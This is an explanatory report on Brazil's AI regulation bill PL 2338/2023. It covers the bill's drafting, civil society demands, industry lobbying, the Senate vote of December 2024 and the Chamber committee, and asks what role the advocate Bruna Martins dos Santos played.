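# Bruna Martins dos Santos and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

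## Who Bruna Martins dos Santos is and how the bill began

Bruna Martins dos Santos is a Brazilian digital rights advocate who works from Berlin. She trained in law, worked on Brazil's internet and data protection legislation, and is now a policy and advocacy manager at WITNESS, an organisation that promotes using video and technology for human rights. She has been a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Rights in Network Coalition), an alliance of Brazilian digital rights organisations that campaigned on Brazil's proposed artificial intelligence law.

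Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023 ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) in May 2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill would prohibit some uses of AI, attach duties to others, and give rights to people affected by AI systems.

### Her career

Martins dos Santos took her law degree at the University Center of Brasilia, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Bruna Martins dos Santos*, a short profile published by a Brazilian research association. Her first documented field was internet legislation. Open Government Partnership's *Bruna Martins dos Santos* credits her with contributing to the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, which sets out rights and duties for internet use in Brazil, and to the general data protection law (LGPD) of 2018. The profile does not specify her role in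 either law. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so they are decent evidence of posts held but weaker evidence of influence.

She then moved to Germany on a German Chancellor Fellowship, an Alexander von Humboldt Foundation award for future leaders, and became a guest researcher at the WZB, the Berlin Social Science Center. During the fellowship she worked with Brazilian organisations including Data Privacy Brasil. The biographies from this period are undated, so the years of the fellowship are uncertain.

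She then became Global Campaigns Manager at Digital Action, a campaigning organisation, where her work concerned the 2024 elections. According to WITNESS's *Bruna Martins dos Santos*, she helped steer the Year of Democracy campaign, led advocacy on protecting elections around the world, and took those concerns to the G20 and the European Parliament. After Digital Action, she joined WITNESS, where she is on the Technology Threats and Opportunities team.

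Alongside these jobs, she has long been involved in international bodies that discuss or run parts of the internet. At the time of her Digital Action profile, she sat on the Multistakeholder Advisory Group of the UN Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which helps plan the forum's annual meeting. She was also a councillor of the Generic Names Supporting Organization, the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domain endings such as .com. ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

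None of these biographies mentions PL 2338/2023.

### The coalition and her place in it

The coalition is older than the AI bill. In a submission to the Senate, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) described itself as a network of 51 academic and civil society organisations concerned mainly with internet access, freedom of expression, personal data and privacy. Its members had taken part in the debates over the Marco Civil and the LGPD, both of which appear in Martins dos Santos's biography. According to its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a series of briefings for deputies, the coalition has followed AI regulation since 2020. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, lists its methods as petitions, letters to legislators, legal analysis, meetings with members of Congress and a campaign against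 facial recognition in public spaces.

Organisations sign the coalition's submissions to the authorities, but a few named people do the work. Cynthia Picolo, a director of the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN), emailed the 2022 submission to the Senate for the signatory organisations. She and two LAPIN colleagues also wrote the coalition's technical note on the bill, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023). Paula Guedes, a researcher in the coalition's AI working group, represented it at a hearing of the Senate's temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, on 2 July 2024. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists her. She also represented the coalition before the Senate's human rights committee.

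Martins dos Santos has none of these roles. Her only documented connection to the coalition is a sentence in Lawfare's *Bruna Santos*, a contributor biography from her WZB period, which calls her a member. The coalition consists of organisations, so her membership is presumably through one of them, but the biography does not name the organisation, date her membership or specify a task. This is too little evidence to attribute the coalition's positions to her, although nothing suggests that she dissented from them.

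Web searches have turned up no statement by her on PL 2338/2023, but press archives may contain one, as may the transcripts that the IGF and ICANN publish of many of their sessions. The Brazilian Senate also publishes stenographic records of its hearings. She writes articles, and Open Government Partnership lists one on what technology companies should do ahead of the 2024 elections. Her views could also appear in interviews or open letters, though a coalition letter signed by organisations might not carry her name even if she helped to draft it. Searching is harder because she publishes both under her full name and as "Bruna Santos", which is a very common name in Brazil.

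### The earlier bill, PL 21/2020

Brazil's Congress first came close to passing an AI law with PL 21/2020, a bill much less detailed than PL 2338/2023. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck presented it in February 2020, and Deputy Luísa Canziani became its rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report and revised text on which a chamber votes. The Chamber of Deputies handled the bill under an urgency procedure and approved Canziani's version on 29 September 2021.

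That version consisted mostly of principles and contained no specific obligations or penalties for companies. It left each economic sector to regulate its own uses of AI, so the health regulator would deal with AI in health care. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University's law school, says the effect was to make regulation the exception. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor, told CIVICUS that industry favoured the bill and civil society pushed hard against it.

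Much of the objection concerned one clause on liability. PL 21/2020 made fault-based liability the general rule for harm caused by AI, so an injured person would have to prove that a developer or operator was at fault. Azevedo and colleagues pointed out how hard this would be with systems whose behaviour even their developers often cannot predict. In its 2022 submission, the coalition also worried that a company whose pricing algorithm colluded with a rival's could defend itself under competition law by pleading that no human had ordered it to. The coalition criticised the bill's definition of AI as too vague to work in law.

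### The Commission of Jurists

The Senate did not vote on the Chamber's text. On 17 February 2022 Pacheco, then the Senate's president, created a Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other AI bills. Azevedo and colleagues present this as a response to criticism from civil society and other sectors. CIVICUS goes further, crediting civil society pressure. Both sources are sympathetic to civil society, though the order of events fits their account.

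The Commission had 18 members and began work on 30 March 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Critics in civil society welcomed its creation but objected to its membership, which lacked racial and regional diversity and came from too few disciplines. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice says this mattered for AI in particular because more than 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black.

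The public hearings took place over four days, 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022, with twelve panels and fifteen minutes for each speaker. At the start of the first day, according to the stenographic record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida asked whether this was the moment to legislate at all. He worried about the speed of the Brazilian process when other governments were still debating. Fabro Steibel of the Institute for Technology and Society wanted a graded law like Europe's but with Brazilian categories, since police use of facial recognition poses a different problem in a country with Brazil's structural racism.

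The next day, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, argued that duties should depend on a system's purpose. He said a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm is much less dangerous than one on a city street, and a law that treated them alike would burden manufacturers for little gain. The full exchange is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

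Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, made the most concrete case for binding rules on 12 May. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she cites research on Brazil's emergency payments during the pandemic. An algorithm decided who received money, with no human review or administrative appeal. Applicants it wrongly refused had to go to court, and declarations of principle would not have helped them. Venturini asked that public bodies carry out human rights impact studies before adopting such systems, and that the Commission have more time.

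On the last day, the panel on civil liability returned to the disputed clause in PL 21/2020. Anderson Schreiber, a law professor, told the Commission that Brazilian law already tends in the opposite direction from the clause, since the Civil Code imposes liability without fault for activities that create unusual risk. He also thought it a mistake to choose any single regime for a technology with so many uses, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

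Martins dos Santos was not among the speakers announced for the first day, and her name is absent from the participant lists for the other three. Other people from digital rights organisations did speak, including Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes and Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, with which she had worked during her fellowship. Its co-director, Bruno Bioni, sat on the Commission. Her connection to the organisation is not evidence that she contributed to the draft. She could still have contributed outside the panels, since the Commission also held an international seminar and received more than a hundred written submissions, some of them from individuals.

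After the hearings, the members split into five groups, on concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk, innovation, and supervision. Each group drafted its own chapters. The Commission approved the result in a 48-minute meeting on 1 December 2022. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes told her colleagues that Brazil's inequality and structural racism had been a constant concern in the drafting.

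### PL 2338/2023

Pacheco turned the Commission's draft into a bill in May 2023. Its introduction is usually dated 3 May, but Azevedo and colleagues give 6 May, which was a Saturday. On 15 August the Senate set up the CTIA to examine the bill together with the other AI proposals, and Senator Eduardo Gomes served as rapporteur.

A bill that starts in the Senate goes through committee and then, usually, to a vote of the full house. If it passes, the Chamber of Deputies reviews it under Article 65 of the Constitution. The Chamber can reject the bill, which ends it, or approve it unchanged, which sends it to the president. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which decides on the amendments. The president may sign the final text or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto. Pacheco's route gave the Senate the final decision on changes to PL 2338/2023, whereas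 the Chamber would have had that decision on PL 21/2020, which began there. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, shows that the Senate shelved PL 21/2020 when it approved the newer bill.

The bill has three parts. The first sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits uses that carry "excessive risk", with stated exceptions, and Mendes's examples included public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour. "High risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, are lawful but bring extra duties for the companies and public bodies that supply or operate the systems. The second part gives rights to affected persons, meaning people subject to a system's decision or output, whether or not they chose to use it. In the bill as Pacheco introduced it, they could, for instance, ask for an explanation of a decision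 and contest it, whatever the system's risk class. The drafters departed from the European model by combining its risk categories with Brazil's habit of legislating through individual and collective rights. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 grants the rights to explanation, contestation and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. The third part covers oversight. The original text required a supervisory authority without naming one, and the Senate later gave the coordinating role to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

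## What digital rights groups asked of the Senate, 2023 to 2024

Coalizão Direitos na Rede published a letter supporting PL 2338/2023 in June 2023, a month after Pacheco introduced it, then spent more than a year asking the Senate to make it stricter. Most of its demands are in two documents. In the technical note of August 2023, Azevedo and colleagues set the bill's wording beside their own. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Open Letter* (2024) is dated 5 July 2024, a day after the latest rewrite of the bill in the CTIA.

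Martins dos Santos neither wrote nor reviewed the technical note, and she is not among the 82 individuals who signed the open letter. Digital Action, which employed her for part of the 2024 election cycle, is among the 63 organisations that signed it. Her employment dates are too vague to establish whether she worked there in July, and an employer's signature would not show that she endorsed the letter. She has no known statement on the bill, and neither text is evidence of her views.

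### Risk classification

Article 13 of the May 2023 text, published by Senado Federal, required suppliers to assess the risk of a system before selling it or putting it into service. They had to keep a record of the assessment even if they concluded that the risk was not high. The authority could reclassify the system.

The bill defined its risk classes by listing uses. Article 14 prohibited three uses as excessive risk. The first was subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger themselves, and the second was systems that do this by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability. The third was illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide their access to goods, services and public policies. Article 17 listed fourteen high-risk purposes, including school admissions, credit assessment, medical diagnosis and border control.

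Article 18 allowed the authority to extend either list if at least one of nine grounds applied, such as the scale of use or the difficulty of reversing the harm. The authority first had to consult any sector regulator concerned, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. It could therefore ban a use of AI without a new law. Azevedo and colleagues asked for a power to add prohibitions, which Article 18 already seems to grant.

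The coalition's biggest objection was to Article 15, on police use of remote biometric identification, in practice mostly facial recognition. The article permitted continuous identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law allowed it and a court authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. It covered crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims and missing people, and crimes in progress. Azevedo and colleagues wanted to delete the article and prohibit biometric identification in public security, whether live or from recordings. They also wanted to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. In their view, the bill in effect permitted several police uses by classing them as high risk.

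Part of their case is that facial recognition makes mistakes. Tests in 2018 found that some commercial products were most accurate on white men and less accurate on Black people and women, and most Brazilians describe themselves as Black or mixed-race. The note also cites police trials in Wales, including one in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts flagged an innocent person. This is weaker evidence against the technology than it seems, because police scanning a crowd are looking for very few people, so even an accurate system will raise mostly false alarms. The trials also date from 2018 or earlier. Still, each false alarm may lead an officer to stop someone. Coalizão Direitos na Rede lists Brazilian cases, including a wrongful imprisonment in Sergipe and a wrongful arrest in Rio de Janeiro. It also cites a study that put the average public cost at 440,000 reais per arrest,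 but gives no comparable figure for ordinary policing.

The other part is about surveillance. People who know that cameras can identify them may stay away from protests, even if the cameras never make a mistake. This seems the stronger argument for a ban, because better software and stricter warrants would partly address the complaint about errors, but more accurate identification makes surveillance more effective.

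Azevedo and colleagues also found a drafting problem in Article 15. It required a court's authorisation even for crimes in progress, which they called unconstitutional because Brazil's Constitution requires no court order to arrest someone caught in the act. Their point is a good one, but it justifies rewriting one exception, not a general ban.

The strongest argument for police use is that the technology sometimes works on serious crimes. Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* reports that it was used to identify people who stormed federal buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Defenders add that trained officers would supervise the systems and answer for mistakes. Azevedo and colleagues reply that supervision cannot make up for the technology's great capacity to discriminate, and that the principle of precaution in Article 3 of the bill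 supports a ban. They do not explain how police should handle a case like January 2023, which their proposed ban on searching recordings would presumably have covered.

By July 2024 the coalition wanted a moratorium if senators would not accept a ban. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a federal law with safeguards at least equal to those for high-risk systems. This was close to Article 15 as introduced, which the technical note had proposed deleting. The debate later moved to the Chamber, where the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, proposed looser rules, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025).

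Some of the open letter's other demands would have restored parts of Pacheco's bill. Article 14 had banned subliminal techniques with a harmful purpose or a harmful effect. The July 2024 version banned only those with a harmful purpose, so a company could have defended itself by denying that it intended harm. The coalition wanted the reference to purpose removed. It also wanted credit scoring back on the high-risk list, with a possible exception for fraud detection. It argued that people need credit to get housing and health care, and that research has found discrimination in the scores.

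According to the coalition, industry representatives told the CTIA that rules like these would cost startups and smaller firms too much, and some speakers compared the preliminary risk assessment with censorship. The coalition called these arguments fallacious. It answered that the assessment only establishes a system's risk and that smaller companies would have lighter duties. Its reply on costs would have been weaker for the bill as introduced, because Article 32 allowed the authority to set easier conditions for small firms but did not require it to.

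### The rights of affected persons

The rights in Chapter II of the May 2023 text applied at every risk level, but some depended on how much the decision affected the person.

| Right | Article | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Information in advance | 7 | Any system |
| Explanation | 8 | Any system, on request |
| Contestation | 9 | Decisions with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests |
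| Human review | 10 | The same decisions, unless review is provably impossible |
| Final human decision | 11 | Effects that are hard to reverse, or risks to life or physical safety |
| Fair treatment | 12 | Any system |

Under a test based on a decision's effect rather than the system's class, someone could contest a damaging decision even if the system that produced it was on neither of the bill's lists.

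Azevedo and colleagues praised this reach, and most of their amendments would have widened it. Their best point was that Article 7 entitled people to information only before "contracting or using" a system, which left out people walking past a facial recognition camera and customers whose credit a bank is scoring. They proposed requiring this information whenever a person interacts with a system or it processes their data. They also wanted the definition of affected persons to cover groups and indirect effects, following Brazil's consumer code, which protects communities as well as individual buyers. They warned that companies could technically comply by giving people more documents than anyone can read.

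Azevedo and colleagues defend a right to explanation against the objection that nobody can fully explain how some deep learning systems reach their results. They call this "black box" story a convenient excuse for keeping trade secrets, and argue that outsiders can judge whether a system is lawful without tracing its every step, for instance by checking the training data for missing groups or testing the results. Twitter's users noticed that its image-cropping software favoured white people over Black people, and independent researchers then confirmed it.

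This is a good argument for audits but a weaker one for Article 8, under which an individual could ask for the main factors behind a single decision. An audit may prove that a system disadvantages Black applicants in general, but a particular applicant may still not know why she was rejected.

In July 2024 the coalition complained that the bill's 4 July version had cut transparency duties and the rights of affected persons. It asked senators to restore Articles 6, 8 and 17 as they stood on 18 June.

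### The supervisory authority

Article 32 left the executive to choose the authority that would write the detailed rules, supervise compliance and punish violations. Article 33 made this authority the central body for the law, and Article 34 required it to coordinate with sector regulators. None of these articles guaranteed its independence.

Azevedo and colleagues wanted an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal identity and budget. Its directors would have secure terms, and nobody could appeal its decisions to a minister or other outside superior. They reasoned that the authority would have to supervise companies and other public bodies, and that both might try to capture it.

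They also thought the authority's powers were too weak. The bill mentioned auditability as a principle but gave the authority no express power to audit AI systems itself. Their amendments would have let it audit systems despite trade secrets, order companies to commission outside audits, and accredit research institutions to see audit data. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which they cite as a model, already gives outside experts a role in investigating large platforms.

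Companies naturally object that auditors would expose their secrets. Under the proposed wording, auditors had to maintain confidentiality and could access protected information only when strictly necessary and when there was a well-founded suspicion of illegality. This is a reasonable compromise, but it would not have helped much in a case like Twitter's, where outsiders noticed the problem before any regulator suspected one.

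The coalition's support for the ANPD was lukewarm at first. The technical note raised no objection to giving it the job, provided it also got wider powers, more money and more expert staff. By July 2024 the coalition counted the ANPD's designation among the bill's improvements. The ANPD had published its own proposed amendments to the bill that May, according to Biometric Update.

Part of the case for the ANPD is that the bill overlaps with the LGPD, which the ANPD enforces. Many AI decisions about people use personal data, and the bill's rights to correct data and to obtain human review have counterparts in the LGPD. A single authority also makes consistent interpretation of the law more likely. But a health regulator probably understands diagnostic software better than a data protection authority does. The CTIA's text proposed a national system that combined both approaches, in which the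 ANPD coordinated and sector regulators kept their own fields. It also included a council for regulatory cooperation (CRIA) and a committee of AI experts and scientists (CECIA). The harder question was which regulator would prevail when they disagreed.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company buys software to filter job applications, and the software rejects a woman before anyone reads her CV. Under the May 2023 text, the software is high risk because Article 17, item III, lists recruitment and the filtering of candidates. The supplier and the employer must document how it works, keep automatic logs, test its accuracy and reduce bias (Article 20). They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (Article 22), share it with the authority and publish its conclusions, excluding trade secrets (Article 26).

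Under Article 7, a job applicant should learn before she applies that the screening is automated, what part humans play in it and what categories of data it uses. The employer could argue that she neither contracted nor used the software, the gap that Azevedo and colleagues wanted to close.

A woman rejected for a job after software assessed her application can demand a free explanation under Article 8. The employer has fifteen days, extendable once by another fifteen, to give her the criteria, the main factors in her case and the source of the data. She may learn that the software marked her down for two years out of work. If the dates are wrong, Article 9 lets her correct them and contest the result, since losing a chance at a job surely counts as a significant impact. If she was on maternity leave during those two years, she has a claim under Article 12, which forbids criteria that look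 neutral but disadvantage a group, unless the employer can show a reasonable and legitimate justification.

Article 10 also lets her ask for a person to review the decision. The reviewer may well reach the same conclusion, and she has no right to the job.

If the employer ignores her, she can complain to the authority under Article 32. The authority can suspend the software and impose fines of up to 50 million reais per violation, which for companies are also capped at 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil (Article 36). She can also go to court, alone or in a collective action (Article 6). Because the system is high risk, she does not have to prove fault (Article 27). But the supplier and the employer are each liable only for their own share of the harm, and Azevedo and colleagues thought victims would struggle to establish what each had contributed.

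Her case also supports a central authority. Banks, supermarkets and hospitals all screen applicants, so if each sector were regulated separately, her protection could depend on who rejected her.

### Public participation

The May 2023 text required the authority to hold consultations and hearings before it issued rules (Article 35), and public bodies to do the same before they used high-risk systems (Article 21). It also required some public participation in updates to impact assessments (Article 25). But no article gave civil society a seat in the oversight structure. The CTIA's version included civil society in CRIA, and in July 2024 the coalition asked that this participation be "effective and meaningful", but did not specify seats or votes.

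More than thirty organisations went further in a joint note of August 2024, Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. They wanted civil society to have an explicit place in the whole national system as well as on CRIA. They argued that CECIA should include people from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and that legislators should commit to hearing a wider range of sectors and disciplines. Paula Guedes, the coalition's usual speaker, signed as an individual, but Martins dos Santos did not sign.

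In the note, Ação Educativa and its co-signatories also returned to the complaint about the membership of the Commission of Jurists. They pointed out that no member was Black or Indigenous, and that the group did not represent the interests that AI affects. Pacheco defended the commission in the justification attached to the bill, saying that he had wanted the most technically advanced text possible, that the members were specialists in civil and digital law, and that they had heard more than seventy experts and analysed each written contribution.

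The signatories conceded that the hearings had partly solved the problem, but complained that the Commission had not adopted recommendations such as the facial recognition ban. That doesn't show that the Commission refused to hear those recommendations. Their better argument is that witnesses get a few minutes to speak, while the Commission's members write the text.

Civil society groups made similar complaints about the CTIA. They said it did not announce one hearing until the week it took place, and had not explained how it chose the speakers. When the CTIA called a new round of hearings in 2024, civil society groups had to push for places. According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the first list of names came entirely from the private sector and consisted disproportionately of white men from the southeast.

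The speakers who eventually appeared were more mixed. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, a member of the coalition, appeared alongside Guedes on 2 July. Senado Federal's transcript also lists Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms companies, and Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of IT businesses. The agenda also included a lawyer from the trade union federation CUT and Juliano Maranhão, a law professor who had sat on the Commission of Jurists. At another session, according to Senado Federal, the speakers included representatives of the banking federation, Google, the president's communications secretariat and an association of writers. These lists are compatible with the coalition's complaint, since they show the outcome of any dispute over speaking places, not the first draft of the speaker list.

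On 9 May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other bodies, including the #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights") campaign, also sent Gomes written comments on his preliminary substitute text, a full replacement draft of the bill. The consumer association Idec (2024), which later signed the open letter, had sent its own comments the day before.

Critics of the bill also asked for more debate. *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório da Inteligência*, an undated open letter to members of Congress on the website of camara-e.net, a digital economy association, called for a wider discussion that included alternative forms of regulation closer to Brazil's legal experience. The coalition saw calls for more dialogue from opponents of binding rules as a way to stall, because companies could keep deploying risky systems while Congress talked.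 This was awkward, since the coalition itself wanted both a more open process and an early vote. In July 2024 it resolved this by backing approval of the bill in the CTIA and the full Senate on condition that senators made its seven changes.

Guedes was still making the coalition's case at a Senate hearing on AI and human rights on 3 December 2024. Around the same time, André Fernandes, a coalition member who directs a technology law institute in Recife, told Brasil de Fato that the text had improved but still had gaps in critical areas.

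## Industry lobbying, the Senate vote of December 2024 and the delay since

Technology companies opposed PL 2338/2023 less openly than they had opposed the "Fake News Bill", an earlier bill to regulate online platforms that Congress shelved in 2024. Google attacked the earlier bill on its Brazilian homepage, and Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. Both companies' reputations suffered, and Google faced a federal police investigation that was later dismissed. The journalist Laís Martins (2025), in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, attributes their change of tactics to this experience. On the AI bill, they relied on sympathetic senators and invited experts from organisations they funded to argue their case.

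### The campaign in the Senate

In March 2024 a Brazilian delegation that included senators and the CTIA's vice-president travelled to Washington. It met US officials, people from think tanks and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After the trip, two of the senators submitted dozens of amendments that would have weakened the bill, some with identical wording.

Identical wording suggests a common author but does not show who it was. Senate sources told the news outlet Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators, according to its report, which appears as the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). To check this, Núcleo requested the names of outside visitors to the CTIA's last sessions, but the Senate refused, saying the LGPD protects them as personal information.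 The evidence that companies wrote the amendments is therefore circumstantial. Supplying legislators with wording is also normal. The coalition's own technical note consisted largely of proposed amendments, although the coalition published them under its own name.

Trade bodies did much of the visible lobbying. The most important was the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which took its proposals to the Senate and the industry ministry (MDIC). Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who opposed the CNI in the debate, told Núcleo that it had significant influence on the bill. The software association ABES and Conselho Digital, which represents online platforms, were among the invited speakers at a Senate hearing on risk classification, according to Senado Federal.

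The CTIA was due to vote in July 2024. On 9 July its chair, Senator Carlos Viana, postponed the vote indefinitely, saying the text needed deeper discussion. He wanted to wait until after October's municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial para depois* (2024). Brasil de Fato blamed the failed vote on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and on resistance from the right. Both explanations may be true, since a delay also helps those who want no law.

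Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, presented a new text on 28 November, and the CTIA scheduled the vote for 3 December. Congresso em Foco reported that government and opposition senators then objected to two points, and that Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond.

### Industry's case

The CNI and the technology companies wanted the law to regulate the final uses of AI, not its development, and to cover only the risks it named. A company could then tell from the law whether its product was high risk. The MDIC also argued that legal certainty would attract investment. The government's official position, however, was that a regulator should be able to add uses as they emerged.

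A closed list offers more certainty, but it would become outdated. Congress would have to legislate again for every dangerous use the list missed, and it has already been considering this bill for more than three years.

Industry had better evidence for its complaint that the bill was too prescriptive. The Institute for Technology and Society counted 56 obligations in the November 2024 version, more than half of which applied equally to the companies that supply, distribute and operate AI systems. In the European Union's AI Act, most obligations fall on developers, according to Laís Martins. Under the Brazilian bill, a small shop that buys a ready-made system could have to repeat its supplier's paperwork. Still, some duties belong with the operator. An employer that screens job applicants, for example, knows things about how it uses the software that the supplier cannot.

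The dispute over cost was mainly about copyright. The bill would require companies to pay rights holders whose work they use to train commercial AI systems. In early December 2024, ABES and other trade bodies warned that the copyright rules "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible". The industry also predicts that companies will train their models abroad, which would undermine 23 billion reais of government investment in AI, according to The Rio Times. Artists and cultural organisations reply that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work without paying for it.

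The threat to leave is credible for the bill's rules on training, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. It is much less credible for most of the bill, since a hospital in São Paulo, for example, has to treat its patients there whatever the rules on diagnostic software.

Business did not speak with one voice. The banking federation Febraban backed the final text, while ABES did not.

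### What changed in the text

The companies' biggest success was getting the algorithms that choose what people see on YouTube, TikTok, X and Meta's platforms off the bill's high-risk list. Drafts had included them, which would have brought duties on transparency and discriminatory bias. On 2 December 2024 Senator Marcos Rogério proposed an article under which only separate, specific legislation could regulate the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. Gomes accepted it and removed the algorithms from the list.

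Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, based his case on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which Brazil is a party. The covenant allows restrictions on expression only if they are set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. He concluded that legislators, not a regulator, must set any AI rules that restrict expression.

This is a reasonable objection to a regulator with open-ended powers over online speech. A platform told to reduce bias in its recommendations would have to change what its users see. But the drafts listed the algorithms as high-risk in the law itself, and that status would have required governance measures, not the removal of posts. Rogério's article also went further than his argument needed. He could have barred the regulator from making rules about content and left the duty to assess risks in place.

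Leaving the matter to future legislation also suited the platforms, because the Fake News Bill was dead. Congress did pass a law in 2025 to protect children online. But according to *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*, an investigation by the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, the Chamber's rapporteur removed or altered sections on the platforms' duty of care after suggestions from Google and Meta.

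The second fight was over "information integrity". According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one draft defined this as an environment that provides reliable, varied and accurate information and encourages free speech. Opposition senators feared that officials would use the principle to censor social media. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders answered that the principle concerned the reliability of AI systems and gave no grounds for making platforms moderate individual posts.

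Senators removed most of the references to it. This probably weakened the bill less than the removal of recommendation algorithms. Zanatta, who does not oppose regulation, conceded that specialists disagreed about what the concept meant, which would make it hard for companies to comply with.

Gomes rejected the proposals of the CNI, which wanted a closed list of high-risk uses, and those of the MDIC, so the regulator kept its power to add uses to the list. That power presumably does not extend to recommendation algorithms, because Rogério's article reserves them for separate legislation. Senators also cut some protections for workers, although Brasil de Fato still listed work among the areas where the approved text protects rights.

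Whether these changes weakened the bill depends on which version it is compared with. Recommendation algorithms were not among the fourteen high-risk purposes in Pacheco's bill of May 2023, so removing them reversed an addition made in the CTIA. The duty to pay for training data was also new, and companies disliked it more than almost anything in the original. But the rights to explanation, contestation and human review now applied only to high-risk systems, which left people harmed by any other system worse off than under Pacheco's bill.

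### The votes of December 2024

The CTIA approved Gomes's text on the morning of 5 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties. It did so by symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Rogério was present, according to Senado Federal's minutes.

The full Senate took up the bill five days later under an urgency procedure. Senators had by then submitted more than forty further amendments. According to the Senado Federal, party leaders requested a special debate on the bill on the day of the vote, and Rogério's party, the Liberal Party, asked for a separate vote on one amendment. Pacheco, the bill's author, was presiding over the Senate and refused to postpone the vote. He also rejected amendments that would have let companies train models on copyrighted work without paying. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December, with four senators recorded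 against.

The coalition got the early vote it wanted, but not the open process it had asked for. The text had changed in the week before the urgent vote, leaving little time for anyone to scrutinize it.

### How civil society judged the result

Digital rights groups mostly thought the text worth passing. Data Privacy Brasil said it "remains protective of fundamental rights". Its analysis for the floor vote, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), gave the bill a strong chance of approval. CIVICUS later called the bill a win for civil society, while acknowledging that senators had reshaped it under pressure from technology companies.

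Reporters Without Borders called the interference by technology companies "concerning" and blamed it, along with pressure from far-right parties, for the exclusion of the platforms' algorithms. Laís Martins described the result as a watered-down version of a very ambitious bill.

These judgements differ less than they seem to. The alternative to the Senate's text was no law at all, or something like PL 21/2020, which had principles but no penalties, rather than the coalition's preferred bill. Compared with either, a text with enforceable duties and a regulator was a large gain, even though it left out the platforms. The coalition still had reason to be unhappy, because it had made its support conditional on seven changes, including a ban or moratorium on facial recognition in public security.

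Searches have turned up no comment by Martins dos Santos on the lobbying or on the Senate's vote.

### The Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber set up a special committee on 20 May. Luísa Canziani, who had written the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020, chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was its rapporteur. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial sobre o PL 2338/2023, 2025) set out public hearings, then a report, then a vote, with speakers holding different points of view on each panel. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), written for Data Privacy Brasil, records twelve hearings by the end of September.

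Much more is known about lobbying in the Chamber than in the Senate, because the Chamber releases visitor records that the Senate withholds. Aos Fatos found that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at least 83 visits to the offices of 15 committee members between May and October 2025.

On 30 September the committee's vice-chair, Adriana Ventura, argued at a hearing for fewer restrictions on AI in public security. OpenAI's chief economist visited her office the same day. On 2 September another member, Vitor Lippi, argued for lenient rules at a hearing on the day he met OpenAI's head of public policy for Latin America. Lippi said that the meeting took place after the hearing and that he had held his views for years. Canziani said that her office received everyone who asked and that no meeting had affected the committee's work.

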